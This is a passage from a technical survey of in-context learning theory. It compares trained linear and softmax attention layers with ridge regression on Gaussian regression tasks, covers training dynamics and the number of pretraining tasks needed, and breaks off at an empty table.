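With a 20-example context, the layer overshoots by 74 per cent in the strongest direction and recovers almost nothing in the weakest. A larger multiple would improve the estimate in the weak directions but worsen the overshoot. Even with 200 examples, where ridge regression is almost exact in every direction, the layer is off by about 40 per cent in both the strongest and weakest directions.

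In the earlier one-dimensional example, with ψ² = 1, σ² = 2 and three examples, the formula gives Γ* = 3/7 ≈ 0.43 if H = 1. Matching ridge regression required Γ = 0.375 for the context (1, 2), (2, 3), (−1, −1) and Γ = 0.1875 for (3, 2), (2, 1), (1, 1). Γ* is larger than both because a typical context has Σx² = 3, while these two have 6 and 14. The layer therefore gives both contexts a slope of 9/7 ≈ 1.29, where ridge regression gives 1.125 and 0.5625.

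### Whether training finds it

The derivation treats Γ as the learned parameter. Wu and colleagues train Γ directly, which makes the problem convex, so any local minimum is global. A real attention layer learns the query, key and value matrices, whose products make up Γ, and the loss is not convex in those matrices. The real layer also has blocks of weights that the simplified form fixes at zero.

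Ahn and colleagues proved that, for noiseless labels and any input covariance, a layer with Γ* in the right block and zeros elsewhere is a global minimiser of the population loss, even when all the weights are free. Restricting the layer to the form xᵀΓu therefore does not raise the minimum loss. The optimal weights are not unique, since doubling one matrix and halving another leaves the output unchanged.

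Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved the matching result for noisy labels when H = I. By the identity for the Bayes gap, minimising the loss means coming as close to ridge regression as the architecture allows, and they show that the closest estimate of β is ηXᵀy with

η = E[β̂ᵀXᵀy] / E[‖Xᵀy‖²],

where β̂ is the ridge estimate. Evaluating both averages gives η = 1/(N + d + 1 + λ), which is the multiple in Γ* divided by N. Mahankali and colleagues also trained, on paper, with labels from nonlinear functions, such as neural networks with random Gaussian weights. As long as the distribution of functions has certain symmetries, including invariance to rotations, the best layer still takes one gradient step for linear regression. Changing the covariance of the inputs has a larger effect, because it turns the plain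 step into a preconditioned one.

Neither result says that gradient descent arrives at the minimiser. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved this for noiseless labels and gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the loss over infinitely many prompts. They merge the query and key matrices into one and the value and output matrices into another. Their theorem requires a particular starting point:

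- The merged value matrix has a single nonzero entry, s, in the corner that multiplies the labels.
- The merged query–key matrix is zero except for its d by d input block, which equals sΘΘᵀ. Here Θ is any matrix for which ΘΘᵀ has Frobenius norm 1 (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and ΘH is not zero.
- The scale satisfies s²‖G‖√d < 2, where G = ((N+1)/N)H + (tr(H)/N)I is the inverse of the noiseless Γ* and ‖G‖ is its largest eigenvalue.

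A random Θ with the right normalisation meets the second condition with probability one. For d = 10, N = 20 and H = I, the third condition allows any s below about 0.64.

These conditions keep training away from a saddle point. Here Γ = cWᵀ, where c is the corner entry of the value matrix and W is the input block. If c and W are both zero, the gradient is also zero and the weights never change. Under gradient flow, c² and the squared Frobenius norm of W change at the same rate. They start equal, so they stay equal, and if c reached zero, W and the prediction would too. But the bound on s makes the initial loss lower than the loss of predicting zero, and gradient flow never increases the loss. The flow therefore cannot reach the saddle point, and it converges to weights whose product is Γ*.

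Zhang, Frei and Bartlett did not determine how training behaves from other starting points. In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) found two fixed points for a layer with merged query and key matrices. Near zero, c grows in proportion to its own size, so when c starts small, the loss stays on a long plateau and then drops suddenly. They also show that whether a layer learns abruptly or gradually depends on whether its query and key matrices are merged or separate. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) studies a related setting in which each prompt has its own random rotation of the input covariance. With two of the weights held at unit norm, training all the other attention weights separately is equivalent to training one number w, whose fifth power replaces the scale of Γ. The fifth power affects how fast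 the loss falls during training but does not appear in the context-length term.

The results for deeper stacks are weaker. Ahn and colleagues restrict each layer to a gradient step with its own matrix. For two layers, with H = I and symmetric matrices, they find that the global minimum is two gradient steps with a separate step size for each coordinate. For more layers, they prove only that certain critical points of the loss correspond to preconditioned gradient descent. When they also let the layers transform the inputs, one critical point for H = I is the curvature-corrected method of von Oswald and colleagues. In their experiments with three layers, the trained weights had the predicted structure.

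### The gap in the running example

Substituting Γ* into the risk gives, for inputs whose covariance has eigenvalues h₁, …, h_d,

ψ² Σᵢ hᵢ (tr H + λ + hᵢ) / (tr H + λ + (N+1)hᵢ).

With H = I, all the terms are equal, and the sum is

ψ²d(d + 1 + λ) / (N + d + 1 + λ).

In the running example ψ²d = 1 and λ = 2.5, so this is 13.5/(N + 13.5). The table compares these exact values with the approximate ones computed earlier for ridge regression.

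| | N = 20 | N = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the layer, against the noiseless value | 0.403 | 0.063 |
| Risk of ridge regression, against the noiseless value | 0.175 | 0.013 |
| Risk gap | 0.228 | 0.050 |
| Ratio of the two risks | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Risk of the layer, against y | 0.653 | 0.313 |
| Risk of ridge regression, against y | 0.425 | 0.263 |

A linear attention layer would need a context of about 64 examples, both in pretraining and at inference, to predict as well as ridge regression does with 20. It would need about 1,030 to match ridge regression with 200.

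As the context grows, the gap between the layer's risk and that of ridge regression narrows, but the ratio of the first to the second rises. The layer's risk has two parts. Shrinkage of the estimate towards zero contributes (1 − 0.597)² ≈ 0.162 for 20 examples and 0.004 for 200. Variation of u around its mean contributes 0.241 and 0.059, respectively. The shrinkage part soon becomes negligible, but the variation part falls only as 1/N and starts much higher than the corresponding error of ridge regression.

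The layer still does worse than ridge regression when the number of dimensions grows with the number of examples. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) compares the best single gradient step with ridge regression as d and N grow with γ = d/N fixed. For ψ² = 1/d, the formula for the layer tends to γ(1 + σ²)/(1 + γ(1 + σ²)) in this limit. With σ² = 0.25 and two examples per dimension, this is about 0.385, compared with 0.175 for ridge regression.

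### The signal-to-noise ratio

For a fixed dimension and a very long context, the layer's risk is approximately ψ²(d(tr H + λ) + tr H)/N and that of ridge regression is σ²d/N. Dividing one by the other gives

1 + (1 + 1/d) · ψ² tr(H)/σ².

The quantity ψ² tr(H)/σ² is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the variance of a label's noiseless part divided by the variance of its noise. Unless d is very small, the layer's risk therefore ends up at roughly (1 + SNR) times that of ridge regression. This holds for any invertible H. In the running example, the SNR is 4 and the layer's risk ends up at 5.4 times that of ridge regression.

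The factor of 5 is the ratio of two variances. The layer's vector u is the mean of the N vectors yᵢxᵢ, and how much these vary depends on the full variance of a label, 1.25 in the running example, because the signal in one direction acts as noise in all the others. In ridge regression, the fit accounts for most of each label, and only the noise, with a variance of 0.25, disturbs the estimate.

Changing the noise level while keeping the signal variance at 1 shows how much depends on this ratio:

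| σ² | Signal-to-noise ratio | Layer's risk relative to ridge, N = 20 | Same, N = 200 | Long-context limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.02 | 1.18 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.24 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 36 | 100 | 111 |

The layer is nearly as good as ridge regression when labels are very noisy, because label noise dominates the error of both, but it is much worse when labels are nearly noiseless. When σ² = 0, ridge regression becomes least squares and recovers β exactly from 10 examples in general position, while the layer still has a risk of 11/31 ≈ 0.355 with 20 examples.

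This is the background to the statement by Wu and colleagues that the pretrained layer "closely matches" optimally tuned ridge regression. Their theorem assumes that the signal-to-noise ratio is bounded above by a constant. If pretraining and inference use contexts of about the same length, both risks are then of the order of

ψ² Σᵢ min(σ²/(ψ²N), hᵢ).

"Of the order of" means equal up to constant factors, which may depend on the bound. In the running example, the expression is 0.125 for 20 examples and 0.0125 for 200. The layer's risk is about 3 times the expression for 20 examples and 5 times for 200, whereas the factors for ridge regression are 1.4 and 1.04. The theorem is consistent with all of these factors, and so with a layer whose risk is five times the Bayes risk. Wu and colleagues say that the layer is not the Bayes estimator and call it a "statistical shortcut" to it. They establish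 that when noise is substantial, the layer's error falls with context length at the same rate as ridge regression's.

The same caution applies to experiments. In their main simulation, Wu and colleagues use d = 100, N = 200, σ² = ψ² = 1 and input variances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, for a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. They observed that the layer's error approached that of ridge regression as the number of pretraining tasks grew. Measured against the noiseless value, the formula gives a risk of 0.066 for the optimal Γ*, and the high-dimensional approximation gives about 0.037 for ridge regression. The layer's risk is therefore 1.8 times as large. Measured against y, as they define the risk, the two values are 1.066 and 1.037, a difference of 3 per cent that is hard to see on a plot.

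### Claims of exact equality

Some papers make a stronger claim. In *Bigger Is Safer*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) derive a bound on how well in-context learning withstands adversarial changes in the task distribution. They claim in Lemma 3.1 that a single layer of multi-head linear attention, pretrained to its global optimum on Gaussian tasks, makes exactly the same predictions as ridge regression with λ = σ²/ψ². As proof they cite both Ahn and colleagues and Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, and add that the layer constructs the operator (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ through its attention mechanism.

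The cited theorems give Γ*, which contains no such inverse. The conflict appears even in a context with one example (x₁, y₁) in one dimension, where ridge regression gives a slope of x₁y₁/(x₁² + λ) and the layer gives Γ*x₁y₁. If x₁ increases while y₁ stays the same, the ridge slope eventually falls towards zero, while the layer's slope grows without limit.

Changing the weights would not remove the difference, because the output of linear attention is always a polynomial in the entries of the prompt, and the ridge estimate is a ratio of polynomials that does not simplify to a polynomial. Mahankali and colleagues make the same point about a single head. The multi-head layer in the lemma can't match ridge regression either, since a sum of polynomials is still a polynomial. The two predictors do agree in the limit of infinitely long contexts, where both recover β.

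Because of the error, Zhang, Zhang and Liu's robustness bound is a result about ridge regression, or about a model deep enough to approximate it, and not about one layer of linear attention. They checked the key derivations in the sections after the lemma with the proof assistant Lean, but those derivations assume the ridge formula.

### Tasks with a nonzero mean

So far the prior has been centred on zero. In practice, related tasks often have something in common, which a prior β ~ N(β₀, ψ²I) with a nonzero mean β₀ can represent. The Bayes predictor is then ridge regression centred on β₀. It uses the estimate

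β₀ + (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ(y − Xβ₀),

so it starts from the shared part and uses the context only to estimate the difference.

A layer of the form xᵀΓu cannot start from β₀. If every label in the context is zero, it predicts zero, whatever the earlier tasks were. In the running example with a mean of length 1, the best Γ gives a risk of 0.632 with 20 examples and 0.111 with 200. When the mean is zero, the corresponding risks are 0.403 and 0.063.

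Zhang, Wu and Bartlett (2024), in *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block*, showed that adding a linear multi-layer perceptron (MLP) after the attention layer solves the problem, while freeing the attention layer's other weights does not. Transformers normally follow each attention layer with an MLP, a small network applied to each token separately. The linear transformer block removes the nonlinearities, so its MLP is a single matrix that multiplies every token after attention.

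The matrix works together with the skip connection, the step that adds the attention output to the original token. Because the query token's label entry is 0, the skip connection contributes nothing to the prediction in attention alone. Let the last row of the MLP matrix be (β₀ᵀ, 1). The MLP then adds β₀ᵀ times the input entries to the label entry, which puts β₀ᵀx into the prediction. The attention layer writes its own correction into the input entries, and the same row turns it into the term that subtracts Xβ₀ from the labels. The result is

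ŷ = β₀ᵀx + ⟨Γ(Xᵀ(y − Xβ₀)/N), x⟩,

which is one preconditioned gradient step that starts from β₀ instead of zero.

Zhang, Wu and Bartlett prove that the best linear transformer block computes exactly this, with the true β₀ and a Γ that reduces to Γ* under the prior used here. Its risk doesn't depend on β₀, so it remains 0.403 and 0.063 in the running example. The block removes the extra risk due to the mean but doesn't change the gap to ridge regression. They also give a lower bound on the extra risk of attention alone, which holds for every choice of weights. With H = I, the bound is about 0.035‖β₀‖² for 20 examples and 0.0033‖β₀‖² for 200. It is far from tight in these cases, but it is proportional to ‖β₀‖², so a large enough mean makes attention alone arbitrarily worse than the block.

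Gradient flow on β₀ and Γ converges to the optimum from any starting point when H is invertible, even though the loss is not convex. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett point out that this theorem doesn't cover training the block's actual weight matrices. They also found that a simpler fix, adding a constant entry of 1 to every token, does not let attention alone reproduce the gradient step from β₀.

Their experiment with GPT-2 models of 6 layers tests whether the MLP matters in ordinary transformers too. The tasks had d = 20, 40 examples and no label noise, and the mean was either zero or 10 in every coordinate:

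| | With MLP | Without MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, mean of zero | 0.003 | 0.024 |
| Loss, mean of 10 in every coordinate | 0.013 | 8.871 |

Removing the MLP hurts performance far more when the tasks share a mean, as the theory predicts. But the labels in the second row have a variance of about 2,020, so even the model without an MLP explains more than 99 per cent of that variance. These models also have softmax attention and several layers, so the result supports the theorem's conclusion but does not show that the models use its mechanism.

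The mean can also enter through the prompt. Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent*, study the same failure of linear attention and find that extra heads cannot remove the error. They trace the error to the initial guess for the query's label, which the standard layout sets to 0. If that entry holds a better guess, the skip connection carries it into the prediction without any MLP. They also find that adding an explicit initial guess to the prompt consistently lowers the squared error of the language models LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on a sentence-similarity benchmark. The models evidently use the guess, but most predictors would benefit from it because it contains information about the answer.

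## What a trained softmax attention layer computes

The formula for Γ* relies on the output of linear attention being a polynomial in the prompt's entries. Practical transformers use softmax attention, which has no such formula. Its output is still close to that of linear attention when the attention scores are small, or when the context is very long and Gaussian. On regression tasks, training drives a layer with two or more heads towards small scores.

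### The expansion for small scores

Take one softmax head that gives example j the score ω xⱼᵀx, where the number ω acts as an inverse temperature, and that multiplies the weighted average of the labels by another number, μ. If a mask keeps the query token out of the average, the head returns

μ Σⱼ aⱼyⱼ,  aⱼ = exp(ω xⱼᵀx) / Σᵣ exp(ω xᵣᵀx).

For small ω, exp(t) is about 1 + t, and the weights become

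aⱼ ≈ (1/N)(1 + ω(xⱼ − x̄)ᵀx),

where x̄ is the mean of the context inputs. The mean comes from the denominator. Because the weights sum to one, an example gets more than an equal share only if its score is above average. With ȳ for the mean label, the output is about

μȳ + (μω/N) Σⱼ yⱼ(xⱼ − x̄)ᵀx.

The first term is the same for every query, so it adds only noise when the prior is centred on zero. The second term is a gradient step on centred inputs. Adding a second head with −ω and −μ cancels the first term and all other even powers of ω, and doubles the gradient step.

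In the context (1, 2), (2, 3), (−1, −1) with the query x = 2, a linear layer with Γ = 1 returns 6, and the centred step returns 4.22. Two heads with ω = ±0.1 give 4.16 when their output is divided by the step size 2μω. With ω = ±1, the same calculation gives 1.90, because each head puts most of its weight on a single example.

Centring matters this much only because the context is so short. For Gaussian tasks, it is equivalent to losing exactly one example, because a rotation of the N context pairs moves their mean into one new pair and leaves N − 1 others, which are independent and follow the original model. In the running example, the best centred step has a risk of 0.415 with 20 examples, compared with 0.403 for linear attention.

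### The weights that training produces

*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* reports experiments with d = 5, N = 40, H = I, ψ² = 1/5 and σ² = 0.1. The layers had ordinary softmax heads with all their weight matrices free. Training started from random weights and ran for 500,000 steps on batches of 256 prompts. It always led to the same patterns:

- The scores depend only on the inputs and equal ω xⱼᵀx, because the relevant block of the merged query–key matrix is ω times the identity.
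- The output depends only on the labels, which the head multiplies by μ.
- Within each head, ω and μ have the same sign.
- With two or more heads, some are positive and some negative. The active heads have almost the same |ω|, and the values of μ sum to about zero.

The two-head model ended with ω ≈ ±0.13 and μ ≈ ±3.5, which makes the step size 2μω about 0.887. The best step size for a centred gradient step is 1/(1 + (1 + σ²)d/N) ≈ 0.879. A four-head model reached the same predictor with one positive head, two negative heads that together replaced the two-head model's single negative head, and one head with weights near zero.

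An approximate formula for the loss explains the patterns. If head i has parameters ωᵢ and μᵢ, the loss is roughly

σ² + (1 − Σᵢ μᵢωᵢ)² + ((1 + σ²)/N) Σₖ (dᵏ/k!) (Σᵢ μᵢωᵢᵏ)²,

with k running from 0 upwards. Early in training the weights are small and only the terms up to k = 1 matter. The k = 0 term pushes the sum of the μᵢ to zero. The others pull each ωᵢ and its μᵢ towards the same sign until Σᵢ μᵢωᵢ reaches the best step size. After that, the higher powers decide what happens. If all active heads have the same |ωᵢ|, the even powers vanish and the odd ones are as small as they can be. The remaining loss falls as |ω| shrinks and μ grows to compensate. In the experiments |ω| first rose and then fell, while μ kept growing.

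The formula has its minimum in the limit ω → 0, where the layer is exactly a centred gradient step. Training stops before reaching this limit, at a point that depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. The derivation assumes the first two patterns and does not prove that training finds them. Its error bound is of order dn²/N^{1/5} for n heads, which is far larger than the loss at N = 40. The evidence for the formula at this size is that it agrees with the measured loss, especially for small weights.

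The result depends little on the exponential. Replacing exp(t) with 1 + tanh(t), 1 + Ct or (1 + Ct)², while keeping the weights normalised, gave the same patterns and step sizes between 0.88 and 1.01. With correlated inputs, the two heads learned opposite multiples of one matrix, which looked more like Γ* than H⁻¹. The claim that this matrix equals Γ* is a conjecture.

### One head, several heads and ridge regression

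A single head cannot cancel the μȳ term. If ω is small, μ has to be large to maintain the step size, and a large μ amplifies the noise in ȳ. If ω is large, the attention weights concentrate on a few examples. For Gaussian scores with standard deviation s, the weighted average over N examples is about as noisy as a plain average over N·exp(−s²) examples. With s = 2 and N = 200, that is fewer than four examples.

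By the approximate loss, the best compromise is ω = 1/√d, which gives s ≈ 1 for a typical query. In the experiment this is 0.45, and the trained head had 0.52. A single head then needs about e ≈ 2.7 times as many examples as a pair of heads for the same risk, so 54 instead of 20. In the running example, the risks against the noiseless value are:

| | N = 20 | N = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| One softmax head (approximate loss) | 0.63 | 0.145 |
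| Two or more softmax heads, ω near 0 | 0.415 | 0.064 |
| Linear attention | 0.403 | 0.063 |
| Ridge regression | 0.175 | 0.013 |

More than two heads bring no further gain when each example has one label. When each example had two labels that depended on overlapping sets of inputs, a four-head model used one pair of heads for each label. A three-head model instead used one head for both labels, positive for one and negative for the other.

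In high dimension, the risks of one head and of several depend on d and N only through d/N. For this regime, *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* proves that the risk of the centred step, measured against y, is at most

1 + 1 / (σ²(1 + σ²d/N)(1 + σ² + N/d))

times the Bayes risk, provided that σ² + N/d > 1. With the values of the running example, this gives factors of 2.09 for 20 examples and 1.19 for 200, while the actual ratios in the high-dimensional limit are about 1.49 and 1.17. The bound becomes infinite as σ² goes to zero, so the paper's phrase "nearly Bayesian optimal up to a proportional factor" calls for the same caution as the claim by Wu and colleagues that linear attention "closely matches" ridge regression.

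In the same experiments, softmax attention also did better on contexts longer than 40 examples, where its error kept falling while linear attention's error rose. But the linear layer still used the factor 1/40 from training. A linear layer that divides by the current context length avoids this problem.

### Ridge regression over a fixed set of inputs

On fresh Gaussian inputs, several softmax heads thus learn to perform one gradient step. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) proved in *In-Context Learning with Representations* that, in a different setting, training one softmax layer produces ridge regression itself.

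The inputs come from a fixed dictionary v₁, …, v_D, and p fixed basis functions, possibly nonlinear, turn an input v into a feature vector f(v). A task is a vector β of p independent coefficients, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The label of vₖ is βᵀ(f(vₖ) + εₖ), where each entry of the noise εₖ has variance τ. Every prompt contains labels for the same N inputs, v₁ to v_N, and the layer predicts the labels of all D inputs.

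The attention scores depend only on the inputs, so the prediction for vₖ is an inner product ⟨y, gₖ⟩ between the context labels and a vector gₖ that doesn't change from prompt to prompt. For an input without a label in the prompt, the best such vector is

gₖ = (ZᵀZ + pτI)⁻¹Zᵀf(vₖ),

where the columns of Z are the features of the N context inputs. This is ridge regression on the features with penalty pτ. The penalty is the usual σ²/ψ², since the label noise has an average variance of pτ and the coefficients have variance 1.

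The layer can perform ridge regression because the matrix it would have to invert is the same in every prompt, so pretraining can store the inverse in the weights. This does not require softmax, since a linear attention layer pretrained with one fixed set of context inputs would also learn the ridge matrix for linear tasks, because pretraining would no longer average over different sample covariances. In the running example, the linear layer's risk with 20 typical inputs would be about 0.175 instead of 0.403. However, the stored inverse is wrong for any prompt with other inputs. Yang and colleagues also give each head a separate output weight for every dictionary entry. This lets the layer handle unknown basis functions, but the layer cannot make predictions for inputs outside the dictionary.

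The number of heads matters more here than in the Gaussian setting. One head can only produce a gₖ whose entries all have the same sign. With at least N heads and Gaussian starting weights, the heads' weight vectors span all N dimensions with probability one, under a mild condition on the inputs. Gradient descent on the population loss then converges geometrically: after t steps, the distance from the minimum loss is at most

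(1 − ηζ/(2D))ᵗ

times its starting value. Here η is the learning rate of the output weights, and ζ is larger when the initial heads span the N dimensions more evenly. A larger dictionary slows convergence.

For any new task with ‖β‖ ≤ B, the mean squared distance between the layer's predictions and the ridge predictions is then at most 2ε with probability 1 − δ, given enough training steps. (For the N labelled inputs, the layer's predictions are compared with the given labels instead.) For small ε, the number of steps needed is proportional to log(1/ε). The logarithm also includes a noise term that grows like τN, and N affects ζ and the permitted learning rate as well. At any fixed N, more training can therefore bring the layer as close to ridge regression as desired.

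In experiments with N = 30, D = 200, p = 20 and 64 heads, the distance to ridge regression fell throughout training, including on tasks whose coefficients had a different mean and variance. With fewer than 30 heads, the training loss stalled far above its minimum, and with 400 heads training diverged. Eight heads were enough for a four-layer transformer.

On tasks from the pretraining distribution, the learned penalty pτ gives the lowest average risk of any predictor that is linear in the labels. Yang and colleagues instead regard Nτ as the best penalty, and conclude that the layer underfits when N < p and overfits when N > p. But Nτ comes from a criterion that adds fresh noise to the context features, and it doesn't minimise the error on new labels. Because Nτ grows with N, it would keep shrinking the estimate even in a long context. With uncorrelated features of variance 1, the estimate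 would approach β/(1 + τ) instead of β.

### Infinite Gaussian contexts

With an infinitely long Gaussian context, a softmax head is linear in the query even if its scores are large. Goel, Soltanolkotabi and Bartlett (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention*, give a short derivation. Let the tokens z have distribution N(0, C), and let the query give each token the score aᵀz. Completing the square shows that

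exp(aᵀz) · φ(z) = exp(aᵀCa/2) · φ(z − Ca),

where φ is the density of N(0, C). Exponential weighting moves the Gaussian to the mean Ca without changing its shape. The constant factor cancels in the normalisation, so the softmax average is Ca. For regression tokens with scores xⱼᵀWx, the average label is βᵀHWx, which is also the limit of (1/N) Σⱼ yⱼxⱼᵀWx.

Barnfield, Sen and Sur (2026), in *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning*, prove the same equivalence when the input covariance varies between prompts. In their model the covariance is I + rrᵀ, with a new random vector r in each prompt, and the coefficient vector is br/(1 + ‖r‖²) for a random number b. As the context grows, Xᵀy/N converges to br, so the layer still has to divide by 1 + ‖r‖², which no fixed weights can do for every prompt. They show that a single attention layer, whether linear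 or softmax with any finite number of heads, has probability zero of converging to the Bayes predictor. If ‖r‖ is the same in every prompt, one linear layer can learn the division and is optimal in the limit.

*Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* bounds the mean squared difference between a head's output on N tokens and its infinite-context limit by c₁ ln(N)/N^{c₂}, where c₁ and c₂ depend on the dimension, the weights and the token distribution. Similar bounds hold for the gradients, so training on long prompts stays close to training in the infinite-context limit. For noiseless regression, with starting weights like those in the theorem of Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, the trained layer's risk falls below any ε > 0 once N is large enough, but this result gives no explicit threshold for N.

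In the accompanying experiments, with d = 5 and a noise variance of 0.1, linear attention had a lower risk than a softmax layer, and the gap narrowed as contexts grew. Both results are expected from the extra factor of e for a single head. *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (2024) likewise states explicitly that one softmax head approximates linear attention when N is much larger than d, but not when d/N stays constant.

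The equivalence also depends on the tokens being Gaussian. Gabet, Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures*, study infinite prompts whose tokens form several Gaussian clusters with a common covariance. A softmax head's output is then the linear term plus an average of the cluster means, with weights that depend on the query, whereas linear attention always weights the clusters by their proportions. Removing noise from such data requires inferring which cluster a point came from. Two softmax heads remove the noise optimally, and linear attention cannot come close with any number of heads. Similarly, in single-location regression, where the answer depends on one token, *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (2025) finds that softmax attention reaches the Bayes risk and linear attention does not.

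### When a linear-attention bound applies to softmax

An upper bound on approximation error is the easiest result to extend from linear to softmax attention. Two softmax heads with opposite signs and small scores can replace each linear head, up to a correction that is small when the tokens average to about zero. For Gaussian regression with one linear head, the correction has the same effect as losing one example, so the bound for N − 1 examples applies even to short contexts. If the softmax layer has only one head, the context must also be much longer than d.

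A lower bound on the risk of linear layers need not hold for softmax layers, and on clustered inputs some softmax layers have a risk below it. In the infinite Gaussian limit, the two kinds of head compute the same functions, so the bound applies to both. For finite Gaussian contexts, the approximate loss is lower for the centred gradient step than for other pairings of positive and negative heads with equal |ω|, but nobody has proved this for the true loss.

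None of these arguments extends the bounds on pretraining error to softmax layers. The convergence theorems described here for in-context regression with softmax heads all use the average loss over infinitely many prompts, so they show what training can converge to, but not how many prompts a softmax layer needs.

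## How many pretraining tasks a linear attention layer needs

Finding the optimal matrix Γ* exactly would take infinitely many prompts. A real pretraining run has T prompts and ends with some other matrix Γ. The pretraining error is then

tr(H(Γ − Γ*)S(Γ − Γ*)ᵀ),

where S is again the second moment of u = Xᵀy/N. Γ has d² entries and each prompt supplies one query label to fit them with, so a natural first guess is an error of order d²/T. The guess is right for uncorrelated inputs and far too pessimistic for strongly correlated ones. At first, every prompt has its own task, so T counts both prompts and tasks.

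### A bound that grows with the number of parameters

One way to bound the pretraining error is to show uniform convergence, meaning that the average loss on the T prompts is close to the expected loss for all allowed weights simultaneously. The weights with the lowest pretraining loss then have nearly the lowest risk too. For a single fixed choice of weights, the average and expected losses differ by about 1/√T. A bound that holds for all choices is larger by a factor that grows with the number of parameters.

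Bai and colleagues apply this argument to their deep ReLU transformers. Their Theorem 21 bounds the excess risk over the best linear predictor for each task. With probability 1 − ξ, and up to logarithmic factors, it is at most

√((κ²d² + log(1/ξ))/T) + dσ²/N.

Here κ is a condition number of the inputs, and N must be at least of order d. The second term is the usual error of least squares with N examples, and more pretraining does not reduce it. The first term is the error from learning the weights during pretraining. The number of layers in their network is proportional to κ (up to a logarithm) and the token length is proportional to d, so κd is roughly depth times width. With κ = 1 and d = 10, a pretraining error of 0.01 takes T = d²/0.01² = 1,000,000 prompts, ignoring constants and logarithms.

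The two terms are equal when T is about κ²N²/σ⁴, which is 640,000 for N = 200 in the running example. (The paper gives the smaller count κ²N/σ², which does not follow from the bound.)

Capacity arguments also apply to softmax attention. *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity* (2026) bounds the risk of softmax transformers using four terms, which account for the finite context, the error of the construction, the finite number of pretraining tasks, and imperfect optimisation. Adding pretraining tasks reduces only the term for the number of tasks.

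The square root makes these bounds loose for a linear layer. Near its minimum, the risk is quadratic in Γ, so an error of order 1/√T in Γ raises the risk by only order 1/T. A bound can use this fact if it is derived for the specific training algorithm instead of for every possible outcome of training.

### Stochastic gradient descent on T tasks

Wu and colleagues do this for a layer that learns Γ directly. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses each prompt once and updates

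Γ ← Γ − γₜ xₜ(xₜᵀΓuₜ − yₜ)uₜᵀ,

where xₜ is the query and uₜ the context vector of prompt t. The step size γₜ starts at γ₀ and halves at regular intervals.

Let h₁, …, h_d be the eigenvalues of H, and let

sⱼ = ψ²hⱼ((tr H + λ)/N + ((N+1)/N)hⱼ)

be those of S, with λ = σ²/ψ² as before. Theorem 4.1 requires γ₀ ≤ 1/(c·tr(H)·tr(S)) for a constant c > 1. Starting from Γ = 0, the expected pretraining error is then at most a constant times the sum of two terms:

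- bias: Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ(gᵢ)² Πₜ(1 − γₜhᵢsᵢ)², where gᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue of Γ*
- variance: (ψ² tr H + σ²) · D_eff/T_eff

The effective number of tasks is T_eff = T/log T, and the effective dimension is

D_eff = Σᵢ Σⱼ min{1, (T_eff γ₀hᵢsⱼ)²}.

The bias is the error that gradient descent would still have if it could use the exact average gradient. It shrinks exponentially in each direction, faster where hᵢsᵢ is larger. The variance comes from the randomness of individual prompts. Its first factor is the variance of a label, which is 1.25 in the running example.

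D_eff is a weighted count of the entries of Γ. In the eigenbasis of H, the loss has curvature hᵢsⱼ along entry (i, j). An entry has full weight if training is long enough to fit it, and almost none if the gradient barely moves it. A larger γ₀ reduces the bias but increases D_eff.

### Why the effective dimension appears

The proof begins by splitting the gradient for one prompt into

xxᵀ(Γ − Γ*)uuᵀ + x(xᵀΓ*u − y)uᵀ.

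The second part has mean zero because HΓ*S = ψ²H². It acts as noise that would disturb the weights even at the optimum. The update is linear in Γ − Γ*, so we can track the effects of the starting point (bias) and the noise (variance) separately.

For the variance, one entry of Γ with curvature a = hᵢsⱼ shows the main idea. Each step multiplies the entry's variance v by about (1 − γa)² and adds noise of order γ²a, in units of the label variance. The entry contributes a·v to the risk, and there are two cases:

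- If T_eff γ₀a is below 1, the noise simply accumulates over T_eff steps to v ≈ T_eff γ₀²a. The contribution is (T_eff γ₀a)²/T_eff.
- If T_eff γ₀a is above 1, v settles near γ and falls as the step size halves, until the steps are too small to change the entry further. At that point γa is about 1/T_eff, and so is the contribution.

Summing over all entries gives D_eff/T_eff.

In the real problem the entries interact, because each prompt updates all of them at once. The covariance of the errors is a linear operator on matrices, and its recursion involves eighth-order tensors. To simplify this, Wu and colleagues first show that the risk depends only on how the operator acts on diagonal matrices, where a simpler recursion bounds the original one. They then solve the simpler recursion using an algebra of operator polynomials, which has only d² degrees of freedom.

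The theorem covers only training on Γ itself. Wu and colleagues leave open the case of separate query, key and value matrices.

### Uncorrelated and correlated inputs

When H = I, all entries have the same curvature. With the largest step size allowed (taking c = 1), γ₀hᵢsⱼ = 1/d², so every entry counts fully once T_eff exceeds d². The bound is then of order d²/T up to logarithms, which is its worst case.

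The running example has 100 parameters, so the plain rule d²/T gives about 10,000 prompts for an error of 0.01. Including the label variance of 1.25 raises this to 12,500. If 12,500 is T_eff rather than T, solving T/log T = 12,500 gives about 150,000 prompts, and the bias is negligible at that point. These counts omit the theorem's constant, but even the largest is well below the million prompts from uniform convergence.

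For correlated inputs, Wu and colleagues work out three cases with ψ² = σ² = 1, tr(H) of order 1 and a large γ₀:

| Eigenvalues of H | Bound on the pretraining error, up to constants |
|---|---|
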